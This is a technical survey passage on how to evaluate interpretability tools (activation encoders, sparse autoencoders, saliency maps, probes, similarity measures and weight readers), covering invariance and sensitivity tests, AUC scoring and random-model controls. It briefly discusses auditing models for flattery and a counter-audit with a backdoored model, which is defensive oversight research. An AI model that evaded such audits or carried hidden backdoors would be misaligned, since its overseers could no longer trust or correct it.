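Which changes count as meaningful depends on the decisions people will base on the code the encoder produces. An auditor checking for flattery needs the encoder to separate flattering models from candid ones. She may also need it to separate a model that flatters everyone from one that flatters only investors, because the two need different fixes. Each distinction needs its own set of test pairs.

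A good pair is minimal, meaning its two inputs differ in only one respect. For an encoder of activations, the pair might be "The bank approved the loan" and "The bank rejected the loan". For a weight reader, the tester can fine-tune the same starting model twice, with the same random seed and the same questions in the same order, but use flattering answers in only one run. If the flattering run also lasted twice as long, a reader that detected only the length of training would pass the test.

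Some properties of an input can't change independently of the others. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, give the example of an electrical circuit, where voltage equals current times resistance, so two circuits can't differ in voltage alone. An encoder that stores only current and resistance has lost no information, since the user can calculate the voltage, but Joshi and colleagues find that existing scores can't distinguish this kind of omission from a real loss. Properties of text can be related more loosely. More polite requests are usually longer, for example, so the tester should add pairs in which the text gets longer but no more polite, and check that the part of the code that represents politeness doesn't change.

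The tester should also write down the expected response before running the encoder, such as which way the label should change or which SAE feature should switch off. A tester who instead picks out the most responsive feature afterwards could easily mistake a chance correlation for a discovery. Joshi and colleagues show that when a code consists of $m$ random numbers, the entry that best matches a given property over $n$ inputs has a correlation of the order of $\sqrt{2 \ln m / n}$, which is about 0.44 for 16,384 features and 100 texts.

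The test is more informative if it includes changes of several sizes. For example, the tester might fine-tune models on data with 0%, 10%, 30% and 100% flattering answers, then measure how far each model's code is from the 0% model's code. The distance should increase with the percentage. If the code changes sharply at 10% and then stays the same, the encoder may be responding to something else that differs between the datasets, such as a stock phrase in the flattering answers. A yes-or-no label can only change abruptly, so the tester should state in advance at what percentage they expect it to change.

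### Matching the size of the changes

A sensitivity test is too easy if the meaningful changes are bigger than the harmless ones. In the two-neuron example, flipping a sign moves the parameter vector by 2, whereas rescaling the first neuron by 1.01 moves it by 0.02. An encoder that just returns the parameter vector has no invariance, but its code moves a hundred times as far for the sign flip as for the rescaling, so it seems to distinguish meaningful changes from harmless ones.

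Rescaling by 2.19 instead moves the vector by 2, as far as the sign flip does. The do-nothing encoder then responds equally to both changes, so the comparison shows that it fails to distinguish them. An encoder that reads the canonical form still responds only to the sign flip.

With text, the tester can match meaningful and harmless edits by the number of words changed. Replacing "approved" with "rejected" changes one word, and so does replacing "bank" with "lender". But an encoder of activations never receives the words, so matching how far each edit moves the activation matters more. These distances can rarely be matched exactly, so a practical substitute is to score the raw distance between inputs the same way as the encoder. If that distance alone separates meaningful from harmless edits 90% of the time, an encoder that also does so 90% of the time is no improvement on it.

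Dropping badly matched pairs lowers this baseline, but it can also make the test too easy by removing meaningful changes that barely move the activation, which are the hardest for an encoder to detect. Testers should therefore report how many pairs they dropped. If a meaningful change leaves the activation exactly the same, no encoder could respond to it, and the failure is in the target model.

### Relative sensitivity

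Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, turns size matching into a single ratio, the relative sensitivity:

$$S_f = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - f(Tx)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - f(Gx)\|^2}$$

Here $T$ is a harmless change and $G$ is a generic change of the same average size, so $\mathbb{E}\|Tx - x\| = \mathbb{E}\|Gx - x\|$. A value near 1 means the function $f$ responds as strongly to harmless changes as to generic ones. A value far below 1 means $f$ has become specifically less responsive to harmless changes.

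What counts as a generic change depends on the data. For images, Petrini compares a slight smooth deformation with random noise. For artificial data built like a language, in which several combinations of low-level features stand for the same higher-level feature, he compares swapping a feature for a synonym with swapping it for a random other feature. The second comparison also works well for text, where the tester can compare replacing a word with a synonym and replacing it with an unrelated word.

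The ratio $S_f$ comes from an experiment on image classifiers in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (Petrini, Favero and colleagues, 2021). The experiment compared random smooth deformations with random noise vectors whose length equalled the average distance that a deformation moved an image. Untrained networks scored about 1. After training, modern architectures scored between 0.01 and 0.1, while the score of a plain fully connected network rose. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, test error was roughly $0.2\sqrt{S_f}$, and the correlation between the logarithms of test error and $S_f$ was 0.97.

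The response to deformations alone was a much weaker predictor of the error. More accurate networks also responded more strongly to noise, and with more training data the response to deformations rose in some networks and fell in others. Petrini and colleagues suggest that a good classifier must change its output sharply near the border between two classes, which makes it more responsive in general. A test that measures only the size of the response to harmless changes could therefore rank a better network below a worse one.

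They also used deformations that shift the picture by one pixel on average, because the effect of much smaller shifts depends mostly on how the software fills in colours between pixels. Text tests have a similar lower limit, since the smallest possible change is one character.

Relative sensitivity doesn't replace a sensitivity test, because a generic change may not be meaningful. A photograph of a cat is usually still a photograph of a cat after noise is added. An encoder that responded strongly to noise and not at all to deformations would have a relative sensitivity of zero even if it gave cats and dogs the same code. A test of an interpretability encoder should compare its responses to harmless changes with its responses to meaningful changes of the same size.

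### A joint score

Once the tester has both sets of pairs, one number can compare them. Let $d_h$ be the distance between the codes of two versions of one input, and $d_m$ the distance between codes across a meaningful change. The chance that a randomly chosen $d_m$ exceeds a randomly chosen $d_h$, with ties counted as half, is known as the AUC, short for "area under the curve":

$$\text{AUC} = P(d_m > d_h) + \tfrac12 P(d_m = d_h)$$

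Suppose the distances for harmless changes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and those for meaningful changes are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. The meaningful change has the larger distance in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

This score avoids the problem that the constant encoder caused for ratios of distances. For the constant encoder, every comparison is a tie, so it scores 0.5, the level of chance. An encoder that returns fresh random numbers also scores 0.5. Dividing all codes by 100 doesn't affect the score, because it doesn't change which distance is larger.

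For labels, the distance is 0 if the label stays the same and 1 if it changes. If $h$ is the disagreement rate under harmless changes and $s$ is the share of meaningful changes that alter the label, the definition reduces to

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac12(1 + s - h).$$

A reader with $s = 100\%$ and $h = 40\%$ has an AUC of 0.8, and so does one with $s = 60\%$ and $h = 0$. The difference may matter a great deal to the encoder's user, so the tester should report $s$ and $h$ alongside the AUC.

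The tester can also compare $d_m$ and $d_h$ separately for each input. Suppose harmless and meaningful changes move the code by 1 and 2 for one input, and by 10 and 20 for another. The meaningful change moves the code further within each input, so the paired score is 1. The AUC over all pairs is only 0.75, because the first input's meaningful change (2) moves the code less than the second input's harmless change (10). The paired score is fair when the user will compare versions of a single input, but a user who applies one cut-off to every input needs the AUC.

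### One figure for each kind of change

An average over kinds of change can hide a complete failure on one of them. If an encoder has an AUC of 1.0 on nine kinds and 0.5 on the tenth, its average is 0.95, even though it responds to the tenth kind no more than to a harmless change. If the tenth kind is a change in whether the model flatters users, the encoder is useless to an auditor looking for flattery. Pooling all the pairs before computing the AUC doesn't help, because with equal numbers of pairs per kind the result is still 0.95.

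Joshi and colleagues found an even larger failure in DCI-D, a popular score for whether a code keeps separate properties apart. To compute it, the tester trains a model to predict each true property from the code and checks whether each entry of the code helps predict at most one property. Joshi's team built an encoder that dropped nine of ten properties, and it still got a perfect score, because each remaining entry was about one property and DCI-D doesn't measure whether properties are missing.

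### A decision rule

To turn these figures into a verdict, the tester fixes two limits before running the encoder, one for each test:

1. Under harmless changes, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate must lie below a stated limit, such as 5%.
2. For every kind of meaningful change, the 95% lower bound on the AUC must lie above a stated threshold, such as 0.9.

The encoder must pass both the invariance test and the sensitivity test. For vector codes, the tester must also set a cut-off for how far a code has to move to count as changed, and use the same cut-off in both tests. If harmless changes always moved a code by 0.6 and meaningful ones by 0.5, the encoder would pass the invariance test with a cut-off of 0.7 and the sensitivity test with a cut-off of 0.4, but it could not pass both with the same cut-off.

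The number of pairs is calculated the same way as for invariance. With paired comparisons and a threshold of 0.9, 29 pairs are enough if the meaningful change moves the code further in every pair, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%. If one pair fails, the tester needs 46 pairs in total. Testing ten kinds of change requires at least 290 pairs, 29 for each kind.

An encoder must pass all ten tests, so adding tests doesn't make a bad encoder more likely to pass by luck, and the tester need not correct for the number of tests. However, the rule makes good encoders more likely to fail. One with a 90% chance of passing each kind, independently of the others, would pass all ten only 35% of the time. It is better to reduce these failures by testing more pairs of each kind than by requiring encoders to pass only most kinds, which would let partially collapsed encoders pass.

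### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers called partial collapse *excessive invariance*. Earlier work on adversarial examples had mostly dealt with tiny changes to an image that alter a classifier's answer but not a person's. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) examined the reverse case, in which the image's true class changes but the classifier's answer doesn't.

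"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" describes an ImageNet classifier that can be run backwards. Its output has as many numbers as the image, of which 1,000 are class scores and the rest play no part in the classification. Combining the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and running the network in reverse produced a picture that looked like the second image but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as VGG19, a standard network, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. A search by gradient descent produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet.

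In a simpler test, a network learned to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 10, in 100 dimensions. It reached 100% accuracy, but Jacobsen and colleagues could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. They trace the problem partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Once a few features are enough to predict the label, the loss does not push the network to use the others. They propose training a second classifier on the numbers that the first one ignores, and penalising the network whenever the second one succeeds.

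Training a classifier to resist small changes to an image can make it miss changes to the image's meaning. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable to class-changing changes than undefended classifiers were. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Robust training makes a classifier give the same answer for every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a training image. Suppose the training image is a handwritten 3, the nearest image people would read as a different digit is a 5 at distance $\varepsilon^*$, and another 3 lies further away. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^*$, training doesn't protect the distant 3, and the classifier may get it wrong. If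 $\varepsilon$ is larger, training forces the classifier to call the 5 a 3.

A distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid the dilemma. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task itself, since it could be used to label each image by its nearest labelled neighbour. Size matching removes an easy way to pass a sensitivity test, but for the same reason, people still have to judge which changes are meaningful.

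They then attacked a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test digits, its answer was provably correct and constant as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4. Within that limit, they edited images by hand to make most people read a different digit, and succeeded for 88% of them. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the edited images. An automated version of the attack changed people's reading of only 37% of images, and the classifier agreed with people on 60%. The guarantee held throughout, but it covered edits that changed which digit people saw.

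Tramèr and colleagues used handwritten digits because no other vision task had strongly robust classifiers at the time. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) later studied photographs in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, though they asked a somewhat different question. For each image, they searched for another that a reference network encodes almost identically, then checked whether a second network also encodes the two similarly. Their score, where 1 is full agreement, was about 0.6 for two ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their initial weights, and about 0.93 for two robustly trained ones. Robust training evidently leads networks to ignore the same changes, but the score doesn't show how many of those changes a person would consider meaningful.

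An encoder can be trained with a penalty for giving different outputs on transformed copies of the same input. If a few of the supposedly harmless rewordings in the training data change the meaning, the penalty trains the encoder to ignore that change, and an invariance test that uses the same rewordings will give it a better score for doing so.

### Two-sided tests of similarity measures

Researchers have applied both tests at once to another interpretability tool, the similarity measure. Such a measure takes the activations of two networks on the same inputs and returns one number for how alike they are. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, wanted these measures to ignore changes that don't affect what a network can do and to respond to changes that do. They compared three:

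- CKA, which checks whether the two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar.
- PWCCA, which looks for directions in the two sets of activations that correlate with each other.
- Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other and measures the remaining gap.

Ding and colleagues tested whether PWCCA is unaffected by changes to the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights. They compared language models of the BERT family that differed only in their seed. PWCCA failed because it measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two such models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of one model.

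The researchers tested whether the measure could detect a loss of information. They deleted the principal components of a layer's activations, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier to judge from what was left whether a film review was positive. They counted a deletion as detected once the measured distance between the damaged and original activations exceeded the distance between two models with different random seeds, which they treated as a harmless difference.

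| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then (originally 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA registered the change only after the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. CKA works with the fourth powers of the activations' singular values, so strong directions dominate the score. Suppose one network's activations have singular values of 10 and 1, and another's have 10 and 0 along the same directions, so that the weaker direction has vanished. The CKA distance between them is 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Procrustes distance is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2, about a hundred times as large relative to its range. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) notes that CKA scores of brain activity also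 favour dominant directions, although CKA and a more common measure still agreed closely overall in that study.

Ding and colleagues then replaced the pass-or-fail tests with graded ones. They took the best-performing network as a reference, measured how far every other network fell short of its performance, and computed the rank correlation between that gap and the network's distance from the reference under each measure. Only Procrustes did well both when they varied seeds and deleted components and when they varied seeds and layers. In the first case, the correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. In the second, PWCCA came last, with 0.76 on one task against 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.88 for CKA.

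The graded tests also showed that changing the seed can alter a model's behavior, contrary to an assumption behind the earlier tests. Ding and colleagues used 100 published copies of BERT that had been fine-tuned with different seeds. The copies performed alike on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on one set of deliberately tricky sentences ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. All three measures tracked this difference to some extent, and PWCCA tracked it best, with a correlation of 0.57. Part of what had looked like PWCCA's failure was therefore a correct response to a real difference. No measure did well on a harder test, which used models that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The correlations with accuracy on numerical reasoning ranged from 0.03 to 0.12.

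*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to 24 similarity measures and six tests, on networks for graphs, language and images. In two tests, the measure should track differences in the networks' predictions. Three others use groups of networks trained to differ in a known way. For example, one group learned from correct labels and another from random ones, or one group could exploit a planted clue that gave away the answer. Networks within a group differ only in chance aspects of training, such as the seed, so a good measure should rate them as more similar than networks from different groups. In the last test, similarity should fall as the distance between two layers grows.

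No measure did well everywhere. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. In detailed results for one network of each type, it separated the planted-clue groups perfectly for graphs and images (a score of 1.00). It scored 0.38 for language, where the best of the 24 measures reached 0.64. PWCCA ordered the layers of the graph and language networks perfectly but had a correlation of 0.11 on the image network. Averaging across these cases would have hidden the failures. Klabunde and colleagues also warn that two networks with identical behaviour may work differently inside, in which case a measure that separates them is not wrong.

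A measure can score perfectly on one of their tests without detecting any differences between networks. The test's score, the *conformity rate*, is the share of comparisons in which similarity across groups is no higher than similarity within a group. Their definition counts ties as successes, so a measure that returned 0.7 for every pair of networks would conform perfectly. They also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which such a measure can't maximise, but its chance level depends on the groups. With two groups of five networks, 20 of the 45 pairs lie within a group and guessing scores about 0.44. With five groups of five, guessing scores 0.17. The area under the ROC curve is easier to compare across tests because guessing always scores 0.5.

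### Changes missing from the list

No list of meaningful changes is complete, so an encoder that passes may still collapse a distinction that nobody thought to test. Anyone who reports a pass should always include the list of changes tested. Testers can still reduce the risk of missing a distinction.

A designer who knows all ten kinds on the list can train the encoder on them, so somebody else should write a few more and keep them secret until the encoder is final. The tester can also draw 30 distinctions at random from the questions users ask. If the encoder handles all 30, then with 95% confidence it fails on fewer than 10% of such questions, though this bound doesn't cover questions users have yet to ask.

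The tester can also search for distinctions the encoder loses instead of guessing what they are. Jacobsen and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues looked for inputs with the same code and examined how they differed. For an encoder of activations, a search among arbitrary vectors could find one that no text produces. The tester can avoid this by encoding a large collection of real texts, finding pairs with nearly identical codes, and having people read them. If one text in a pair is a threat and the other is a joke, the tester has found a new kind of change to add to the list.

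Ding and colleagues suggest a *counter-audit*, in which the tester collects models with known differences in behaviour and checks whether an interpretability tool's output reflects those differences. Their example is a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misclassify certain inputs. A weight reader that gives the same description of the model with and without the backdoor has failed, however well it did on the original list.

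### Codes that react but can't be read

An encoder can also respond to every meaningful change and still be useless. For example, an encoder could put a network's weights into canonical form and then apply a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input into a fixed-length string. In exact arithmetic, reordering and rescaling neurons would never change the hash, while almost any change to what the network does would change it completely. This encoder would have an AUC of 1.0 for every kind of change on the list, but nobody could learn from the hash whether the network flatters users.

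Two parts of the test design catch this encoder. The first is the use of changes of several sizes, because the hash changes as much when 10% of the training answers flatter users as when all of them do. The second is the expected direction of the change, because the tester can't predict which hash a flattering model will have. For vector codes, the tester can check direction by training a simple classifier on some of the pairs to identify the flattering model in each, then testing it on pairs from other models. The classifier will do well on the new pairs if the code represents flattery consistently, but with the hash it will be right only half the time.

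The classifier should be no more powerful than whatever the user will apply to the code, or it may do work that the user can't. In the digit experiments, for example, computing the brightness sums in advance more than doubled a reader's accuracy, although it added no information. No classifier is needed when the code is a label, because the user reads it directly. If the code is text, the tester has to compare claims instead of words, since the wording may change while the claim the user relies on stays the same.

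## Controls that replace the model or its data with random ones

The sensitivity tests in the previous section change one thing at a time. A blunter test removes everything the target model learned by replacing it with a model that has the same architecture but random weights. The interpretability tool's output also depends on the input text or image, the model's architecture and the tool's design, and any of these can make the output look plausible. The test keeps all three the same, so if the output doesn't change, researchers can't use it to find out what the trained model learned.

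### Saliency maps and edge detectors

The best-known version of this control concerns *saliency maps*, which mark the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's answer. The simplest map is the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score of a class. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests on the gradient and several refinements of it.

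"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used two tests. The weight test replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the saliency map with the original after each step. The label test shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a second classifier until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, and compared its maps with those of a classifier trained on the true labels. The second classifier could learn the shuffled labels only by memorising them, so it did no better than guessing on new images.

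Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients as it backpropagates through each ReLU, produced the same maps in the weight test no matter how many layers were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and GradCAM maps together, did too. A developer who used Guided Backprop or Guided GradCAM to diagnose a classifier's mistake would get the same map from a classifier that had learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that highlights sharp transitions in an image without using a model.

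For methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, such as integrated gradients, the result depends on whether the comparison between maps keeps the signs of the scores. For example, a strip of pixels might have four background pixels with value 0 and four ink pixels with value 1, with gradients at the ink pixels of $(1, -2, 3, -4)$ in the trained network and $(3, 1, -4, -2)$ in the random one. The background pixels score 0 in both maps, whatever their gradients. The rank correlation between the maps is $-0.03$ with signs and 0.86 with absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difference on real images. With signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With absolute values it stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several blocks of the network were random.

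### Objections to the test

A network's architecture shapes its gradients even when its weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a single convolutional layer that applies one small filter across the image, passes the results through a ReLU and sums them. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform region these are either all on or all off, so the gradient is constant there and edges stand out, even if the filter is random. A map that doesn't change when the model is randomized may therefore carry information about the architecture, though none about training.

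Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to randomising layers from the top down. While the top layers are random, the lower ones still have their trained weights, and a channel with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output. Even a faithful map should therefore change only partly. They also show that uninformative, noisy maps do very well in the test, since one sample of noise rarely resembles another. An encoder that returned fresh random numbers would pass for the same reason. They conclude that the test is a poor way to rank methods.

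Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task confounds the result. In a picture of a digit on a black background, the ink is both the most prominent feature and the only one that could determine the class, so a correct saliency map looks much like an edge map. Using simple tasks they designed, they found that some of the original conclusions may reflect the tasks more than the saliency methods.

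Later work revised both the saliency maps and the randomisation test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) computes a map for every class and removes pixels that matter less to the chosen class than to other classes, which makes gradient-times-input maps much more sensitive to random weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified responds to random weights. Results also depend on the similarity measure. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the same maps look more alike before and after randomisation under ordinary correlation than under rank correlation. Hedström and colleagues (2024) proposed two versions of the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. One averages out noise by sampling, and the other measures how much more complex a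 map becomes once all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps.

### Control tasks for probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a target model's activations. High accuracy might mean that the model represents the property, or that the probe is powerful enough to learn it from almost anything. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) separate these explanations with a control task that gives each distinct word a fixed random label, so that "table" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7. The target model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word gets which. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, and another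 scores 96% and 70%, the second is far more selective (26 points against 5), so its accuracy is better evidence about the model. In the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer predicted part of speech slightly more accurately, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The standard way to check an SAE feature's label is to test whether the label predicts where else the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined what results this test gives when the target model has learned nothing.

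They trained SAEs on several layers of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each:

- all weights redrawn at random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained word vectors kept;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every word vector, so that a word looks different each time it occurs.

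They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model with 70 billion parameters wrote a label for each feature and, given only the label, judged whether the feature was active on marked words in new texts. The score is the AUC of those judgements. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version fed with noise scored near chance. The reconstruction scores of the trained and random versions were also much closer to each other than to those of the noise version. In the smallest model, the label scores separated the trained version from the random one, which agrees with an earlier finding on one-layer transformers. The gap narrowed as the models grew.

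The noise version suggests that this happens because a random network transforms the word "bank" in much the same way each time, so a feature can respond to "bank" and receive an accurate label. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different words. A feature active only on "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different words has $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

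They add a mathematical reason why a random network might suit an SAE. Suppose a word's vector is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ has many entries but only a few active ones, $D$ squeezes them into fewer dimensions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon,$$

which contains the same sparse $z$ with different directions. An SAE could then find structure that was in the words all along. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

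On this account, the label score correctly measures whether a label predicts a feature's activity. The label "active on the word 'bank'" does predict it, even in a random model. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the SAE has found something the target model learned.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

The other way to run the control is to keep the trained model and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In an SAE, the encoder decides when a feature is active and the decoder holds its direction. They trained three restricted versions beside the ordinary one:

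- *Frozen decoder*: the directions stay at their random starting values.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or more.
- *Frozen encoder*: the weights that decide when a feature is active stay random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The table gives their results for one type of SAE (BatchTopK) on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE has 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time. Each value is an average over three training runs.

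| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing with five features | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The paper's summary says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on explained variance (0.79 for the baselines against 0.85), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each baseline figure comes from whichever baseline did best on that score. No single baseline reaches all three figures, so it helps to consider each score separately.

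Explained variance clearly separates the versions. The soft-frozen SAE leaves 45% more of the variance unexplained than the trained SAE, and the SAE with the frozen encoder leaves 3.5 times as much as the trained one. The frozen decoder is also only partly random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to match the covariance of real activations. With uniformly random directions, its explained variance was only 0.430.

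**Label scores** came from GPT-4o-mini, which wrote a label for each of 200 features and then guessed which of 100 texts activated it. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. The score depends only on when a feature is active, which the soft-frozen SAE learns freely, so the small gap is not very surprising. The frozen encoder is the harder test, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for chance.

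**Probing** tests whether the best one or five features can identify a concept such as the sentiment of a review. Guessing again gives 0.5, so the trained SAE's best single feature is 22 points above chance and the frozen encoder's is 14. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baselines' success to dictionary size, since among tens of thousands of features some will match a concept by luck. Random features also respond to real activations, so they pick up some of what the target model represents, and much of the probing score therefore comes from that model.

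**Causal editing** tests whether features can change one fact and leave others alone. The tester copies selected feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the rest. On layer 12 of Gemma, the soft-frozen SAE scored as well as the trained one. On a layer of Llama-3-8B, the score barely distinguished good SAEs from bad ones, so a small gap there is weak evidence about any of them. An SAE that had failed to train, explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the target fact and preserve everything else.

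The soft-frozen constraint also leaves features more room to learn than it seems to. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with one of the random starts is below $10^{-315}$, but a feature can still move part of the way towards a useful direction. If $r$ is the random start and $v$ is a useful direction at right angles to it, the vector $0.8r + 0.6v$ satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $v$. Two random vectors in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which caps the similarity with $v$ at about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and explained variance to 0.691. The editing score therefore holds up when directions are mostly random, but not when they are entirely random.

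### What a small gap leaves open

When a random version scores nearly as well as the trained one, a high score is no longer evidence that training found the right features, though the trained SAE may still have found them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents its results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs. Heap and colleagues likewise don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They cite a study of chess and other board games in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

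In the simpler of two synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, where all true features are equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. On Gemma, frozen versions of the TopK SAE came close to the fully trained one on the standard scores. Korznikov and colleagues take this to mean that the synthetic success doesn't carry over to real models. But TopK SAEs may recover real features in Gemma too, if the standard scores don't measure this. We can't tell which explanation is right from this comparison, because nobody knows Gemma's true features.

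The gaps are also larger than "match" suggests. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three training runs per version, the remaining comparisons don't establish equality. Establishing it would require an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance.

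Korznikov and colleagues give two answers to the objection that SAE features carry meaning in groups and so it is unfair to judge them singly. The first is the result from the five-feature probes, where the best frozen version trails by 2.6 to 7.1 percentage points. They call these gaps marginal, but on layer 12 of Gemma the error rate rises from 15% to 20%, a third more errors. The second answer, which is stronger, is that people label and edit features one at a time, so a dictionary that made sense only in groups would not support the way they use it.

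Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern by varying the amount of training data. SAEs trained on 5 million activations came close to a reference trained on 500 million in reconstruction and probing. Yet when the researchers paired up the features of the two dictionaries for one type of SAE on Gemma, only 2% met a strict standard of similarity, rising to 29% with 50 million activations. The usual scores barely registered that most of the individual features were different. This doesn't prove that the features are arbitrary, since they also cite work suggesting that unstable features cluster in subspaces that do recur from run to run. Matching features between runs is still a useful companion to the frozen baselines, because it looks directly at the features people label. (It leaves open whether a feature stays active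 when someone rewords the text.)

### Weight readers that take the answer from elsewhere

The corresponding control for a weight reader is to scramble the weights. Deleting them exposed the language model that always answered F, but scrambling them preserves the input's length and format. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed shuffled the numbers within each weight array of a small CIFAR-10 classifier, which lowered its accuracy from 82% to 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 still named CIFAR-10 as the training data, though its stated confidence fell from 90% to 45%. It correctly reported that a pattern separating vehicles from animals was missing, but it didn't identify the weights as scrambled.

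Ahmed considers this weaker evidence than a gentler control provides, because shuffling destroys the structure that any reader would need. In the gentler control, he moved the vehicle classes to different output positions and left the rest of the network unchanged. Claude found the vehicle group in its new place but named the classes in the standard CIFAR-10 order, and it got all nine pairs of classes it interpreted wrong. It had used the weights to find the group and its memory of CIFAR-10 to name the classes. Ahmed ran each control only once, so the result shows that this error can happen but not how often.

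A model trained to read weights can learn a similar shortcut. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to predict the outputs of tiny transformers from their weights. Each transformer sorted short sequences into ten classes and had about 2,000 weights, not counting its word vectors. They turned each row of every weight matrix into one input token for the language model, and used a different transformer at each training step so that the language model couldn't memorise any of them.

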